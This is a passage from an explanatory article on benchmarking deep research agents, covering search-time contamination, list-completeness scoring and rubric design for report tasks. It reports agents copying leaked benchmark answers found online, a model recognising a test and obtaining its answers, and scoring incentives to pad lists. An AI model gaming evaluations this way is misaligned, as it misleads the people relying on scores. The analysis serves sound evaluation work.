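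The effect on a benchmark score depends on two things:

score inflation = share of questions leaked × (accuracy on them with the leak − accuracy without it)

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Those questions make up 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, so the effect on the whole test is about half a point (0.034 × 15). This is small, but companies advertise leads of a point or two.

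A matching web address doesn't show what the agent learned from the page. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three levels of exposure:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include addresses associated with the benchmark, such as a dataset page or an exam-preparation site.
- **Question context:** a page contains the question's wording or very specific background to it, without the answer.
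- **Explicit answer:** a page contains both the question and its answer.

They detected the first with a list of address patterns, the second by measuring the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question, and the third with a language model as judge. They then ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical and scientific questions. MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, was the most exposed. The agent found explicit answers to 507 of its 2,089 questions.

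Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. This figure matches the gap on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions for which it encountered no benchmark metadata. But it found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most about 2 points to its score. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences between the questions. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions for which it encountered no metadata. Leaks are unlikely to have lowered its scores, so these gaps probably also reflect differences between the questions.

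The evidence from within single runs is better because it compares the agent's predictions on the same question. On MedMCQA, 19% of predictions were correct just before the agent found an explicit answer, and 79% one step later. The agent was clearly copying the answer it found, although the 19% is somewhat too low because it counts missing predictions as wrong.

Frequent leaks don't always inflate scores much, however. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can hardly have raised its score by more than a couple of points.

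Pang and colleagues tested five open agents on BrowseComp with and without a filter against leaked copies. The filter lowered four agents' scores by 0.1 to 2.7 points. The fifth, Agents-A1, had leaks in 11.2% of its runs. The filter cut its accuracy on those questions from 91.6% to 46.5%, and its overall score from 63.4% to 58.3%. This moved Agents-A1 from just above to just below the team's own Glasseeker-9B, so they had an interest in the result. Even so, a 5-point correction is much larger than the gaps between the top models on BrowseComp.

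Anthropic's corrections give an idea of the scale for stronger models. In March 2026, the company ran an improved detector over BrowseComp results that it had published the month before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the changes:

| Model and setup | Newly flagged solutions | Anthropic's correction | BrowseComp score |
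|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | Re-run without the leaks; 8 still correct | 86.81% → 86.57% |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | All marked wrong | 83.97% → 83.73% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | Re-run without the leaks; 5 still correct | 82.62% → 82.07% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | All marked wrong | 74.72% → 74.01% |

If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the multi-agent Opus 4.6 solutions wrong instead of re-running the questions, the score would have fallen by 0.87 points rather than 0.24. Re-running is fairer, because an agent that finds a leaked answer may also be able to solve the question without it. The corrections cover only leaks the first detector missed, so they don't measure total leakage. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.6 had recognised the test and obtained its answers.

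### Fresh questions, block lists and fixed corpora

Each of the main remedies deals with only part of the problem, and each makes it harder in some way to compare scores.

| Remedy | Answers from memory | Leaked copies on the web | Comparing scores over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions | Prevents most, until newer models learn the facts | Doesn't prevent | Each new set is a different test |
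| Block lists | Doesn't prevent | Prevents known copies | Scores depend on the version of the list |
| Fixed corpus | Doesn't prevent | Prevents, if the corpus has no copies | Easiest, but knowledge from training grows |

Of the three, only fresh questions reduce reliance on memory, and the effect wears off. LiveBrowseComp's closed-book scores below 2% apply to models available in the spring of 2026. A later model may have been trained on text about the same films and software flaws, so testers need to repeat the closed-book check on every new model. Once closed-book scores rise, someone has to write a new set, and 40% on the new set may not be equivalent to 40% on the old one. Running older models on both sets would help testers compare scores, as would human solve rates like the 30% and 31% above. All this takes a lot of work; for each of LiveBrowseComp's three review checks, three people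 examined every question and a fourth compared their findings.

Fresh questions also need protection from leaks as soon as they are public. The LiveBrowseComp team released theirs on Hugging Face, the same site where Han and colleagues found leaked answers. One precaution is to limit searches to pages older than the benchmark, but search engines' date filters are unreliable. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested these filters on forecasting questions. Google's filter let through at least one page with important information from after the cutoff date for 71% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 81%.

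Block lists cost much less and keep old questions usable. Pang and colleagues' filter blocks dataset sites, code repositories and any address, query or search result that contains a benchmark's name. But it can only stop copies that someone has thought of. A broad list may also block legitimate sources, such as a code repository that holds the evidence for a question about software. When a company extends its list, its old scores become outdated, as Anthropic's did within weeks. Two BrowseComp scores are comparable only if the testers blocked the same pages, which published results seldom make clear.

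With a fixed corpus, a tester can repeat a run years later on the same pages. *CAFE* (2026), which presents a method for training search agents, uses BrowseComp-Plus for this reason. But models scored 19.7% to 44.5% closed-book on BrowseComp-Plus questions (see the table above), so a fixed corpus doesn't remove the advantage of already knowing the answers. That advantage will probably grow as new models learn more while the questions stay the same.

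Restricting where an agent searches doesn't always prevent leaks, either. It works only if the sources don't overlap too closely with the text of the questions. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, an agent that searches curated sources, and found no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. They then gave it questions written from articles in PubMed, a medical database that Valyu searches, and found contamination on more than half of them.

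Results can also be hard to compare when some models are tested on the live web and others on a fixed corpus. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives BrowseComp-Plus scores for models with up to 36 billion parameters and live BrowseComp scores for larger ones. The live scores come from different agent setups and are "not strictly comparable" even with each other. The reported scores therefore don't show how much the largest model improves on the smaller ones.

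A careful tester therefore has to combine remedies and publish the details with each score. Angulo and colleagues argue that a benchmark's makers can't certify that it is free of search-time contamination, because such contamination depends on what a particular agent could reach in a particular run. They want every published score to come with a record of the contamination controls, in which "unknown" is an acceptable entry. They distinguish five types of contamination, four that happen through training and one that happens during the run. They had coders examine 41 documents, including company releases and evaluation papers, and none dealt with all five types.

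## Asking for a complete list instead of one answer

Unlike a BrowseComp question, a request for all the clinical trials of mRNA vaccines that began in 2024 has no obvious stopping point, because finding ten trials doesn't rule out an eleventh. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this request as an example of what single-answer tests leave out. Google released the benchmark, with 900 prompts in 17 fields, in December 2025, and the paper followed in January 2026.

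A complete list requires three things that a single answer mostly doesn't. The agent has to gather items from many sources, because no one page has them all. It has to notice when two names refer to the same item, such as Burma and Myanmar. It also has to decide whether the list is complete or there are items it hasn't found yet.

According to the dataset card on Hugging Face, 65% of DeepSearchQA's answers are sets and the rest are single answers. The share that tests whether an agent can decide when to stop searching is smaller, because some of the sets are answers to questions with several parts. One prompt asks how many research chairs each of five named Canadian universities gained or lost between 2008 and 2012. The answer key has five items, but the prompt already makes that number clear by naming the universities.

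### Finding the small countries

One DeepSearchQA prompt comes from someone choosing countries for a case study on vaccination. It asks for every country with a population between 1 and 2 million, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. The agent must use World Bank data from 2023, leave out countries with no immunisation figure for that year, and return only a comma-separated list.

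An agent can sensibly start with population, which rules out most countries. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, stays in, and Slovenia, with about 2.1 million, drops out. The agent then checks life expectancy for the remaining countries, and finally immunisation. None of these lookups is hard, but in the first step the agent may list small countries from memory instead of going through the full table. The later steps only remove countries, so any country it omits at the start will be missing from the final list.

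Some prompts have longer chains of conditions. In one, a person moving house wants British cities where the average home costs under £200,000, then the five English ones with the most green space, then the three of those with the highest employment, and finally those without a clean air zone. If the agent misses one city at the start, another may take its place in the top five, and the final answer can omit a correct city and include a wrong one.

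The limits can also lead to errors in the answer key. Gupta and colleagues' outline of the vaccination task has life expectancy "> 75" and immunisation "> 85%", but the prompt includes countries exactly on the limit. The World Bank gives immunisation rates as whole percentages, so a country at exactly 85% is quite possible. The World Bank also revises its figures for past years, which could move a country across a limit after someone has recorded the answer.

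### Checking that nothing is missing

Gupta and colleagues checked their answers in three phases. First, three reviewers researched each prompt without seeing the recorded answer. Next, the team compared the reviewers' findings with that answer. Finally, where the two differed, the team decided whether the recorded answer needed correcting, the reviewer had made a mistake, or the prompt was ambiguous. They dropped the ambiguous prompts.

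This check is good at catching one person's slip but less good at catching an item that everyone misses, since reviewers who rely on the same incomplete page will agree on the same incomplete list. It also takes a lot of skilled work, which grows with the size of the answer. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean benchmark of 228 tables, tried to automate the check. One agent builds a table, a second lists the members from the question alone, and Jeong keeps the table only if the two lists largely agree. This takes much less skilled work, but the two agents may miss the same items, and the filter probably throws out some of the hardest tables because agents disagree on them.

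### Partial and strict credit

Suppose that a key has 8 items and an agent submits 10, of which 7 are right. Its precision, the share of submitted items that are correct, is 7/10 = 0.70. Its recall, the share of correct items that it submitted, is 7/8 = 0.875. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is

2 × 0.70 × 0.875 / (0.70 + 0.875) ≈ 0.78

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't make up for very low precision with perfect recall. If it submits 100 names that include all 8 correct ones, its F1 is only 0.15. Under strict credit, which counts only a perfect list, the agent with 7 right answers out of 10 gets zero.

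Gupta and colleagues report F1 and also sort every response into one of four classes. With a key of 8 items, they work like this:

| Submitted items | Precision | Recall | F1 | Strict credit | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | Fully correct |
| 8 right, 3 wrong | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0 | Correct with extraneous answers |
| 7 right | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.93 | 0 | Partially correct |
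| 7 right, 3 wrong | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.78 | 0 | Partially correct |
| 5 wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fully incorrect |

For prompts with a single answer, F1 is either 1 or 0, and naming two candidates counts as a failure even if one is right.

F1 penalises wild guesses but rewards moderately likely ones, so Gupta and colleagues are only partly right that it penalises agents for padding their lists with guesses. If an agent has *c* correct items among *s* submitted and the key has *g* items, F1 equals 2*c*/(*s* + *g*). Adding an item that has probability *p* of being right raises the expected score whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(*s* + *g*), which is half the current F1. An agent that submits 7 of the 8 correct items and no wrong ones has an F1 of 0.93, so it gains on average by adding any item more than 47% likely to be right. With an F1 of 0.60, the threshold is 30%. An agent tuned for F1 will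 therefore learn to include doubtful items, and the lower its F1, the more doubtful they can be.

The most useful score depends on how the reader will use the list. Three extra entries are acceptable if the reader will check every entry, but not if the reader will paste the list straight into a filing. F1 treats a missing item and a wrong one as about equally bad, but for a safety auditor looking for every dangerous product, a missing item is worse.

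The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each item in the answer key as found or missing, then lists any extras. According to the dataset card, using a different judge or grading prompt would probably change the results by a statistically significant amount. Some prompts ask for the items in order, such as a Texas district's high schools from highest to lowest attendance, but the formal score ignores order.

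### From 66% fully correct to an F1 of 95

Kaggle, the Google company that hosts the leaderboard, tested ten systems for the January paper. The table shows five of them. The "partially correct" figures are 100% minus the total of the other three classes.

| System | Fully correct | Partially correct | Correct with extras | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.09% | 13.66% | 10.30% | 9.95% | 81.90 |
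| GPT-5 Pro | 65.18% | 12.57% | 8.12% | 14.13% | 78.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.56% | 20.77% | 9.89% | 12.78% | 76.86 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.24% | 23.93% | 11.74% | 20.09% | 66.45 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.01% | 21.15% | 4.18% | 50.66% | 40.20 |

Google's agent came first on Google's benchmark, but it led GPT-5 Pro in fully correct answers by less than one point, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. The agent's F1 is almost 16 points higher than its fully correct rate. Gupta and colleagues call this gap the "Last Mile Problem", meaning that agents find most of the items but miss an obscure one or add one that doesn't belong. The agent got partial credit on about 24% of the prompts. Those prompts account for the whole gap, so its F1 on them averaged about 0.66, well below what a nearly perfect list would score.

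Agents fail for very different reasons. When asked which US airports improved their punctuality ranking, GPT-5 Pro found the right spreadsheet, replied that it couldn't open Excel files in the chat, and stopped. That failure was largely due to its tools. The Gemini agent went on to other sources and got part of the answer. On another prompt, GPT-5 Pro failed to follow instructions: it found the full list of botanists whose papers are in an Oxford library but didn't remove those who had held a particular professorship.

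Gupta and colleagues also ran the Gemini agent several times on each prompt. The fully correct rate rose from 67.18% with one run to 74.51% with two, 81.72% with four and 85.71% with eight. They don't explain how they chose among the eight answers, but they most likely counted a prompt as solved if any of the eight matched the key, as in LiveBrowseComp's pass@4 scores. A user, who has no key, would get a fully correct list from a single run about two times in three. After eight runs, they could have up to eight different lists without knowing which to trust. Choosing the most common list might help, but not if the correct one appeared only once.

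On that reading, the figures also show that the agent tends to fail on the same prompts repeatedly. If each run had an independent 67% chance of success on every prompt, at least one of two runs would succeed on 89% of the prompts, but the actual figure is 75%. The agent failed all eight runs on about one in seven prompts, and some of those prompts may have faulty answer keys.

Reported scores have since risen a lot. LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark results, listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 93.1 in June 2026. LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* page listed Moonshot's Kimi K3 at an F1 of 95.0 in July. If partially correct lists still average 0.66, an F1 of 95 means that between 85% and 95% of lists are fully correct.

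However, the companies reported these scores themselves, and Moonshot didn't disclose its test setup, which can affect scores a lot. Wizwand's *Deep Search Question Answering on Deep SearchQA* lists Claude 4.5 Opus at 80 in March, twice its F1 in the January paper. The model's name is the same, so the difference presumably comes from the tools, the limits or the scoring. Leaks may also inflate scores, because anyone can read DeepSearchQA's prompts and answers on Hugging Face. Jeong releases the Korean tables only on request for this reason.

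### Filling whole tables

DeepSearchQA's lists are mostly short. In *WideSearch*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked for whole tables because they think a lot of research is easy but overwhelming in volume. One of their 200 tasks asks for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows and 2,665 cells. On a sample of 100 tasks, people took an average of 2.3 hours and consulted an average of 44 web pages per task.

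The scoring program matches the agent's rows to the answer key's using a column that identifies each row, here the date, and then checks the cells. It computes F1 scores for cells and for rows, where a row counts only if every cell is right, and a success rate, which is the share of tables with no errors. OpenAI's o3 had the best success rate, in a setup where a main agent delegates parts of the task to other agents.

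| | Cells (F1) | Rows (F1) | Perfect tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one agent | 52.6% | 34.0% | 4.5% |
| o3, several agents | 57.3% | 37.8% | 5.1% |
| One person, any tools | 82.4% | 69.2% | 20.0% |

The human row is based on only 20 tasks, so 20% means four perfect tables. But it still shows how hard it is to earn credit when every cell in a table this large must be right. Someone who gets 99.9% of cells right, with errors falling at random, would produce a perfect 1,000-cell table only 37% of the time. When Wong and colleagues gave Kimi K2 up to 128 attempts at each task and took the best result, its F1 for cells came close to 80%, but it got fewer than 20% of the tables entirely right.

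The partial scores are more useful for finding out what went wrong. Recall was well below precision in every part of the test, so the agents' errors were mostly omissions. Wong and colleagues found that agents often failed to split the request into enough searches, or gave up after one failed search. They had also wanted to test dedicated deep research products, but these tended to return long reports with several tables instead of the one required, much like the products that scored zero on BrowseComp-Small.

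WideSearch's automatic judges matched human judgments at least 97.8% of the time, but Wong and colleagues had already revised any task on which the automatic and human scores differed by too much. Even a small error rate also affects the score for perfect tables more than the score for individual cells, because one wrong decision by the judge is enough to fail a table.

These results are for models from 2025. Agents had a similarly low average success rate, 2.39%, on *DeepWideSearch* (2025), which combines wide collection with multi-step reasoning. Jeong's tests of 20 agents in 2026 suggest that finding the members of a set has become much easier than filling in their details. One agent, for example, scored 92.8 for finding the right members but 53.7 for complete rows. Jeong calls the first score "Item-F1", but Wong and colleagues use that name for a score on individual cells, so the two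 Item-F1 scores can't be compared.

One of Jeong's tasks asks who won each of 17 Korean provinces in two elections, along with details such as party, turnout and age. The results page lists the 34 names, but the ages are in separate biographies. Across the benchmark, agents usually got dates and names right and did worst on free text. Neither more searching nor more spending closed the gap.

### Scoring the claims behind an answer

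A table can be correct even if the agent has no evidence for it. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced LiveDRBench, a benchmark that makes evidence part of the answer. Its 100 tasks include identifying a flight incident from its description and finding papers that anticipate a research idea. The agent returns a list of claims, each with subclaims that support it or add detail.

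In the materials tasks, the claim is the name of a material and the subclaim is the paper that reports its properties. One question begins with a direct band gap of 3.37 electronvolts and an exciton binding energy of 60 millielectronvolts. Those values fit zinc oxide, a well-known semiconductor, so a model might guess the material from memory. Under Java and colleagues' rule, a pair of material and paper scores zero unless both are correct.

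In general, a correct claim's score is the fraction of its subclaims that are right, and a wrong claim scores 0. Suppose an agent makes one correct claim with all its subclaims right, another correct claim with only half its subclaims right, and one wrong claim. Standard precision is the average score, (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. The strict version is the lowest score, 0.

OpenAI's research agent had the highest overall F1, at 0.55, compared with 0.33 for Perplexity and 0.24 for Gemini. On the materials tasks it scored 0.74 for papers and 0.50 for materials, but only 0.31 when both had to be right, so a test that checked only the material would have given it a much higher score. On tasks that ask for an exhaustive list, such as films that meet several conditions, its precision was 0.81 but its recall only 0.53. Wong and colleagues found the same tendency to leave things out.

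Java and colleagues also dealt with incomplete keys by checking every claim from every agent by hand and adding the correct ones to the key before computing the final scores. In the earlier example with 8 recorded items, suppose that one of the agent's three "wrong" answers turns out to be right. The key grows to 9 items, the agent now has 8 right out of 10, and its F1 rises from 0.78 to 0.84. Strict credit is even more sensitive to missing items, because an agent that found all 9 would have scored zero against the old key. However, the hand check covers only the agents in the original test. If a later agent finds a tenth item, it will lose points for a correct answer unless someone checks that answer by hand.

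### How close a list comes to research

Compiling a complete list is a large part of many real jobs, including market surveys, literature reviews and patent searches. These benchmarks measure how much of the list an agent finds and how well it judges when to stop searching, which single-answer questions hardly test. LiveDRBench also checks sources to some extent. Together, they cover much of what single-answer questions miss about collecting information.

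Asking for a complete list tests judgement much less, because the prompts settle most of the difficult questions in advance. The vaccination task specifies the source, the year and every limit, so an agent never has to decide which of two conflicting figures to believe. Even with a perfect list, the person who sent the task still has to choose a country to study, which depends on whether the reported rates are reliable and which country would make a useful comparison. DeepSearchQA also gives every item in its answer keys equal weight, although a reader would usually mind a missing market leader more than a missing minor firm. Gupta and colleagues suggest weighting items by importance in a future version.

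Java and colleagues deliberately left out report writing. They argue that broad, reasoning-heavy search defines deep research, and that turning the resulting claims into a report is a separate writing problem. This separation works well when the claims are independent, as with a list of films, but less well when they conflict, because deciding how much weight each claim deserves also takes reasoning. The LiveResearchBench results showed that good coverage doesn't guarantee deep analysis. In LiveDRBench's research-idea tasks, the agent must explain how each paper anticipates the idea, but only the papers count toward the score, so an agent could get full marks for listing the right papers even if every explanation were bad.

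## Setting report tasks and writing the marking criteria

A report benchmark has no answer key, so every score depends on what its makers ask for and what they give marks for. In the artistic-styles task, an agent that writes well but only about European painting loses marks because the task's makers decided that the report should also cover Islamic and Indigenous American art. Another examiner could reasonably have set a narrower task.

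### Where the tasks come from

The number of DeepResearch Bench tasks on each topic, such as finance or health, is based on real user queries, but experts proposed the tasks themselves. Du and colleagues collected 96,147 queries that people had sent to a chatbot with web search. A language model kept the 44,019 that seemed to need several rounds of searching, some analysis and a report, and sorted them into 22 topics. Du and colleagues gave each topic the same share of the benchmark's 100 tasks as it had of these queries. They then invited people with a doctorate or more than five years' experience to propose the tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Because the experts aimed for difficulty, the tasks are hard requests on popular topics, not a sample of what people want to know.

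The 100 tasks in *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, are closer to real use. Perplexity started with requests that people had sent to its own research agent, rewrote them to protect privacy, and made them harder to keep them difficult for future agents. Much of this process can run automatically, with people reviewing the tasks at the end, so Perplexity can keep producing new ones. The requests are probably skewed too, because customers tend to use a product for work they expect it to do well.

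Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took ideas for the 101 prompts in *ResearchRubrics* from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions. The prompts include consumer research and creative writing as well as technical subjects. In the paper's example of how a prompt was revised, a misspelt question about whether social media is good or bad for us becomes a request for an analysis of each key area of society, with positive and negative effects and evidence from academic studies, journalism and case studies. The final version is much easier to mark fairly, but few people would type a prompt like that.

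### What an incomplete request leaves open

Real users leave out a lot of what benchmark prompts include. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. In 176 of the 203 cases in which a researcher rephrased a question after seeing the agent's answer, the final version added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a place, 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference, such as the criteria for a comparison.

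The study's sample of three people is tiny, but its main experiment doesn't depend on how common each gap is. Wen and colleagues took queries from three benchmarks, including all 100 in DeepResearch Bench, and had a model remove or blur one kind of detail at a time, or all kinds at once. One complete query asks which countries widely accepted home delivery of HIV drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the query didn't mention the pandemic, a report about delivery schemes in the 2010s would be a reasonable answer, but it would fail when marked against the complete query.

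The experiment measures exactly this loss:

effect = score of the answer to the shortened query − score of the answer to the complete query

Both scores use the complete query's criteria. Across three agents and three benchmarks, removing the scope or blurring the technical terms lowered scores significantly in most combinations, while removing preferences usually mattered less. The share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly, but the agents often answered a different question from the one the user had in mind.

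The agents rarely asked what the user meant. Most often they did not indicate that anything was missing from the request, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Current benchmarks do little to reward asking. In a single-turn test such as ResearchRubrics, an agent that replied with a question instead of a report would meet almost none of the criteria.

Many benchmark makers deal with the problem by adding the missing details to the prompt in advance. LiveResearchBench's art history prompt, for example, specifies the audience, the format and the date. According to the summary *FINDER and DEFT*, the OPPO AI Agent Team's benchmark FINDER takes prompts from DeepResearch Bench and adds guidance on length, format and scope. It has 419 checklist items for 100 tasks, or about four per task, on matters such as structure and depth of analysis.

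More detailed prompts make marking fairer, but they don't test whether an agent can work out what the user needs. Stating the audience in the prompt may not help much. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepResearch Bench II* that an undergraduate doesn't need every concept explained and that a professor may still need some background.

Sharma and colleagues instead keep some prompts open and give marks for requirements the prompt doesn't state. For example, a report on a medical treatment should mention side effects or costs even if the prompt doesn't ask about them. The researchers also rate how open each prompt is. Gemini's research agent averaged 71.2% on the most fully specified prompts and 63.0% on the most open ones, while OpenAI's fell from 69.8% to 64.9% and Perplexity's barely changed. Scores may fall because agents have trouble guessing what an open request requires, but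 the marking may also be more arbitrary, since two experts are less likely to agree on what a vague request implies.

### Criteria from a model

DeepResearch Bench uses a procedure called RACE, in which a judge model writes the criteria. Du and colleagues chose four qualities to mark: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. For each task, the judge proposes weights for these qualities several times, and the program averages them. The judge then writes specific criteria under each quality, with weights that add up to 1. Finally, it reads the agent's report alongside a reference report on the same task and marks both on every criterion. The April 2025 version of Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, wrote the reference reports.

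Here is an invented example with marks from 0 to 10:

| Quality | Weight | Agent's report | Reference report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Depth | 0.4 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Instruction-following | 0.2 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Readability | 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Weighted mark | | 7.2 | 8.0 |

Each mark in the table is itself a weighted average. The agent's 7.0 for comprehensiveness could come from a mark of 8.0 on a criterion with weight 0.6 and 5.5 on another with weight 0.4. The final score is the agent's share of the two weighted marks:

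score = 100 × target / (target + reference) = 100 × 7.2 / (7.2 + 8.0) ≈ 47.4

A report that gets the same mark as the reference scores 50, whether both are excellent or both are poor. A score of 50 therefore means the report is as good as the work of Google's agent in April 2025. To score 60, a report needs one and a half times the reference's mark. If the reference has 8.0 out of 10, the report would need 12, and even a perfect 10 would score only 55.6.

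The formula makes big differences in quality look modest on the leaderboard. In the first published results, Gemini scored 48.9, OpenAI 47.0, Perplexity 42.3 and Grok 40.2, a range of less than nine points. Dividing a score by 100 minus that score gives the approximate ratio of the agent's marks to the reference's. Gemini's reports received about 96% of the reference's marks, and Grok's about 67%.

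Du and colleagues reply that close scores are normal for this method and not a concern, because RACE's average scores for the agents rise and fall with those given by human experts. They advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences instead of absolute values, and compare scores of 45 and 50 to human marks of 90 and 100. The advice about proportions is slightly off, because a score of 45 is 10% lower than 50 but corresponds to a mark about 18% lower.

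Accepting the compression was reasonable because the judge tended to give every report a high score when it marked them one at a time. RACE also agreed with experts more often when it used the reference report, picking the same winner in 71.3% of paired comparisons, compared with 66.6% without it.

The criteria are a bigger concern. The judge writes them from the request without researching the subject, so it can list the obvious subtopics but may miss the finding a specialist would consider decisive. For a report on a new drug, it could easily write the criterion "discusses safety" but is less likely to include the one trial that changed doctors' minds. Sharma and colleagues also object that the method is circular, since models write both the criteria and the reference reports. In the original setup, the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as the agent that wrote the references.

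Du and colleagues anticipated part of this by fixing the four qualities themselves, because criteria that a model wrote from scratch could stray far from what they wanted to measure. They also point out that the experts agreed with one another 68.4% of the time, and that RACE agreed with the experts slightly more often. But their comparisons suggest that tailoring the criteria to each task adds little. Using one fixed set of criteria for every task gave 68.3% agreement with the experts, and dropping all the weights gave 71.1%. Agreement about which report is better also cannot reveal a missing criterion if both reports omit the same important point.

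### Criteria from experts

People wrote all 2,593 criteria in ResearchRubrics. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second returned them for revision until they were good enough, and a third made the final changes. Sharma and colleagues put the total at over 2,800 hours of work, or slightly more than an hour per criterion, including time spent on everything else.

Each prompt has between 20 and 43 criteria, with weights from −5 to +5. Positive criteria describe things a good report should do, and negative ones describe faults. The judge decides whether the report satisfies a criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The score is

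score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

The paper illustrates this with three criteria from the social media task:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers at least five areas of society | +5 | Satisfied | +5 |
| Mentions a policy or regulatory response in at least one area | +3 | Not satisfied | 0 |
| Makes blanket statements without citations, especially about mental health | −4 | Partly satisfied | −2 |

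The points add up to 3 and the positive weights to 8, so on these criteria alone the report scores 37.5%. If it had made no unsupported statements, it would have scored 62.5%.

Sharma and colleagues also tried a simpler version in which "partly satisfied" counts as "not satisfied", so a report gets no credit for a partial merit and no penalty for a partial fault. In the example, this removes the two-point penalty and raises the score from 37.5% to 62.5%. Over the whole benchmark, however, Gemini's score drops from 67.7% to 61.5%, presumably because most of the weight is on merits.

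Mandatory criteria have a weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, but a report can fail one and still score well. For example, meeting two optional criteria worth 3 and 2 points makes up for missing a mandatory one worth 5. Sharma and colleagues warn that a report scoring 60% may have dangerous gaps or may be sound but unpolished. Someone choosing an agent should therefore ask for the results on the mandatory criteria separately.

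Expert criteria reflect what particular experts know. The experts here are people with a strong background in science or engineering who are good at designing tasks and familiar with the field, rather than specialists in each prompt's subject. The criterion about policy responses gives four examples, all American. A judge should also accept a European law, but a judge that relies on the examples might not.

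Even so, examples seem worth including. Sharma and colleagues found that they brought the judge's verdicts slightly closer to those of human graders. Having a model rewrite the criteria in more detail reduced agreement, which fell from 0.76 to 0.56 for Gemini's reports, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is a good argument against letting a model embellish what experts wrote, but it doesn't show how well a model would write criteria from scratch.

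Li and colleagues raise a different objection to both expert and generated criteria. When a criterion requires a report to cover five areas of society, the judge has to spot errors from memory, such as the misdated mosque in the art history report. But a deep research task is supposed to require information that a model doesn't already have, so the judge may miss them.

### Criteria from published articles

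Li and colleagues therefore built DeepResearch Bench II around expert articles that already contain the answers. They searched for openly licensed reviews on questions like those in DeepResearch Bench and kept 132 that relied on public information, involved substantial analysis and didn't depend on laboratory experiments.

A model turns each article into a task and a list of criteria, then marks the article against that list. If the article meets fewer than 90% of the criteria for either information or analysis, the model starts again, because it has probably made something up. Annotators remove duplicates and clarify the wording, and experts in the field check what remains. The experts spent more than 400 hours on 9,430 criteria, or about two and a half minutes on each. Each task has about 71 equally weighted criteria, and a report's score is the share it meets.

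This benchmark's criteria contain the answers. For example, a report on why small cities lose workers must say that the available jobs don't match the workforce, whereas another benchmark might only require the report to give reasons. A judge can check this without knowing anything about labour markets, so a report with a plausible but invented explanation will fail. But a report that makes a well-supported case for a different explanation, such as housing or wages, will also fail.

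Omissions raise the same problem. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes a task that asks for a review of portfolio management covering classical theories, machine learning and rebalancing methods. The agent, built by the Chinese company Meituan, planned 19 subsections but lost marks for omitting Treynor, an economist known for his work on asset pricing, and CPPI, a strategy for limiting losses. Another expert might have left them out too.

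Li and colleagues answer that every criterion has to be essential to the task, and that their experts removed unnecessary points taken from the article. They also argue that the articles went through several layers of checking and reflect a consensus, although they concede that their annotators' judgement could introduce bias. These safeguards probably remove the oddest criteria. But 71 is a lot of essential points for one question, and a reviewer reading the source article may overestimate how necessary its points are.

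One way to find out would be to mark a second expert's article on the same question against the list. If it met only 60% of the criteria, an agent's 50% would be close to an expert's score. Until someone does this, the scores can't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that agents fall far short of human experts. The only expert article in the comparison is the one that supplied the criteria, and the 90% rule guarantees that it does well.

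Lists like these also favour long reports, because each extra relevant fact may earn a mark and irrelevant ones lose none. Judging by how the published part scores combine into totals, about three-quarters of the criteria concern recalling information rather than analysing or presenting it. Meituan's agent was built to cover as many requirements as possible, and its makers admit that its reports can be "lengthy, dense, or repetitive".

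An agent could also find the source article, so the prompt lists it as off limits. According to the code repository for *DeepResearch Bench II*, the judge gives −1 instead of 1 when a report meets a criterion by relying on a blocked source. For commercial agents, though, the prompt is the only barrier, and Li and colleagues found that it didn't stop every leak. Listing the article may even help the agent a little, since the title hints at what the report should contain.

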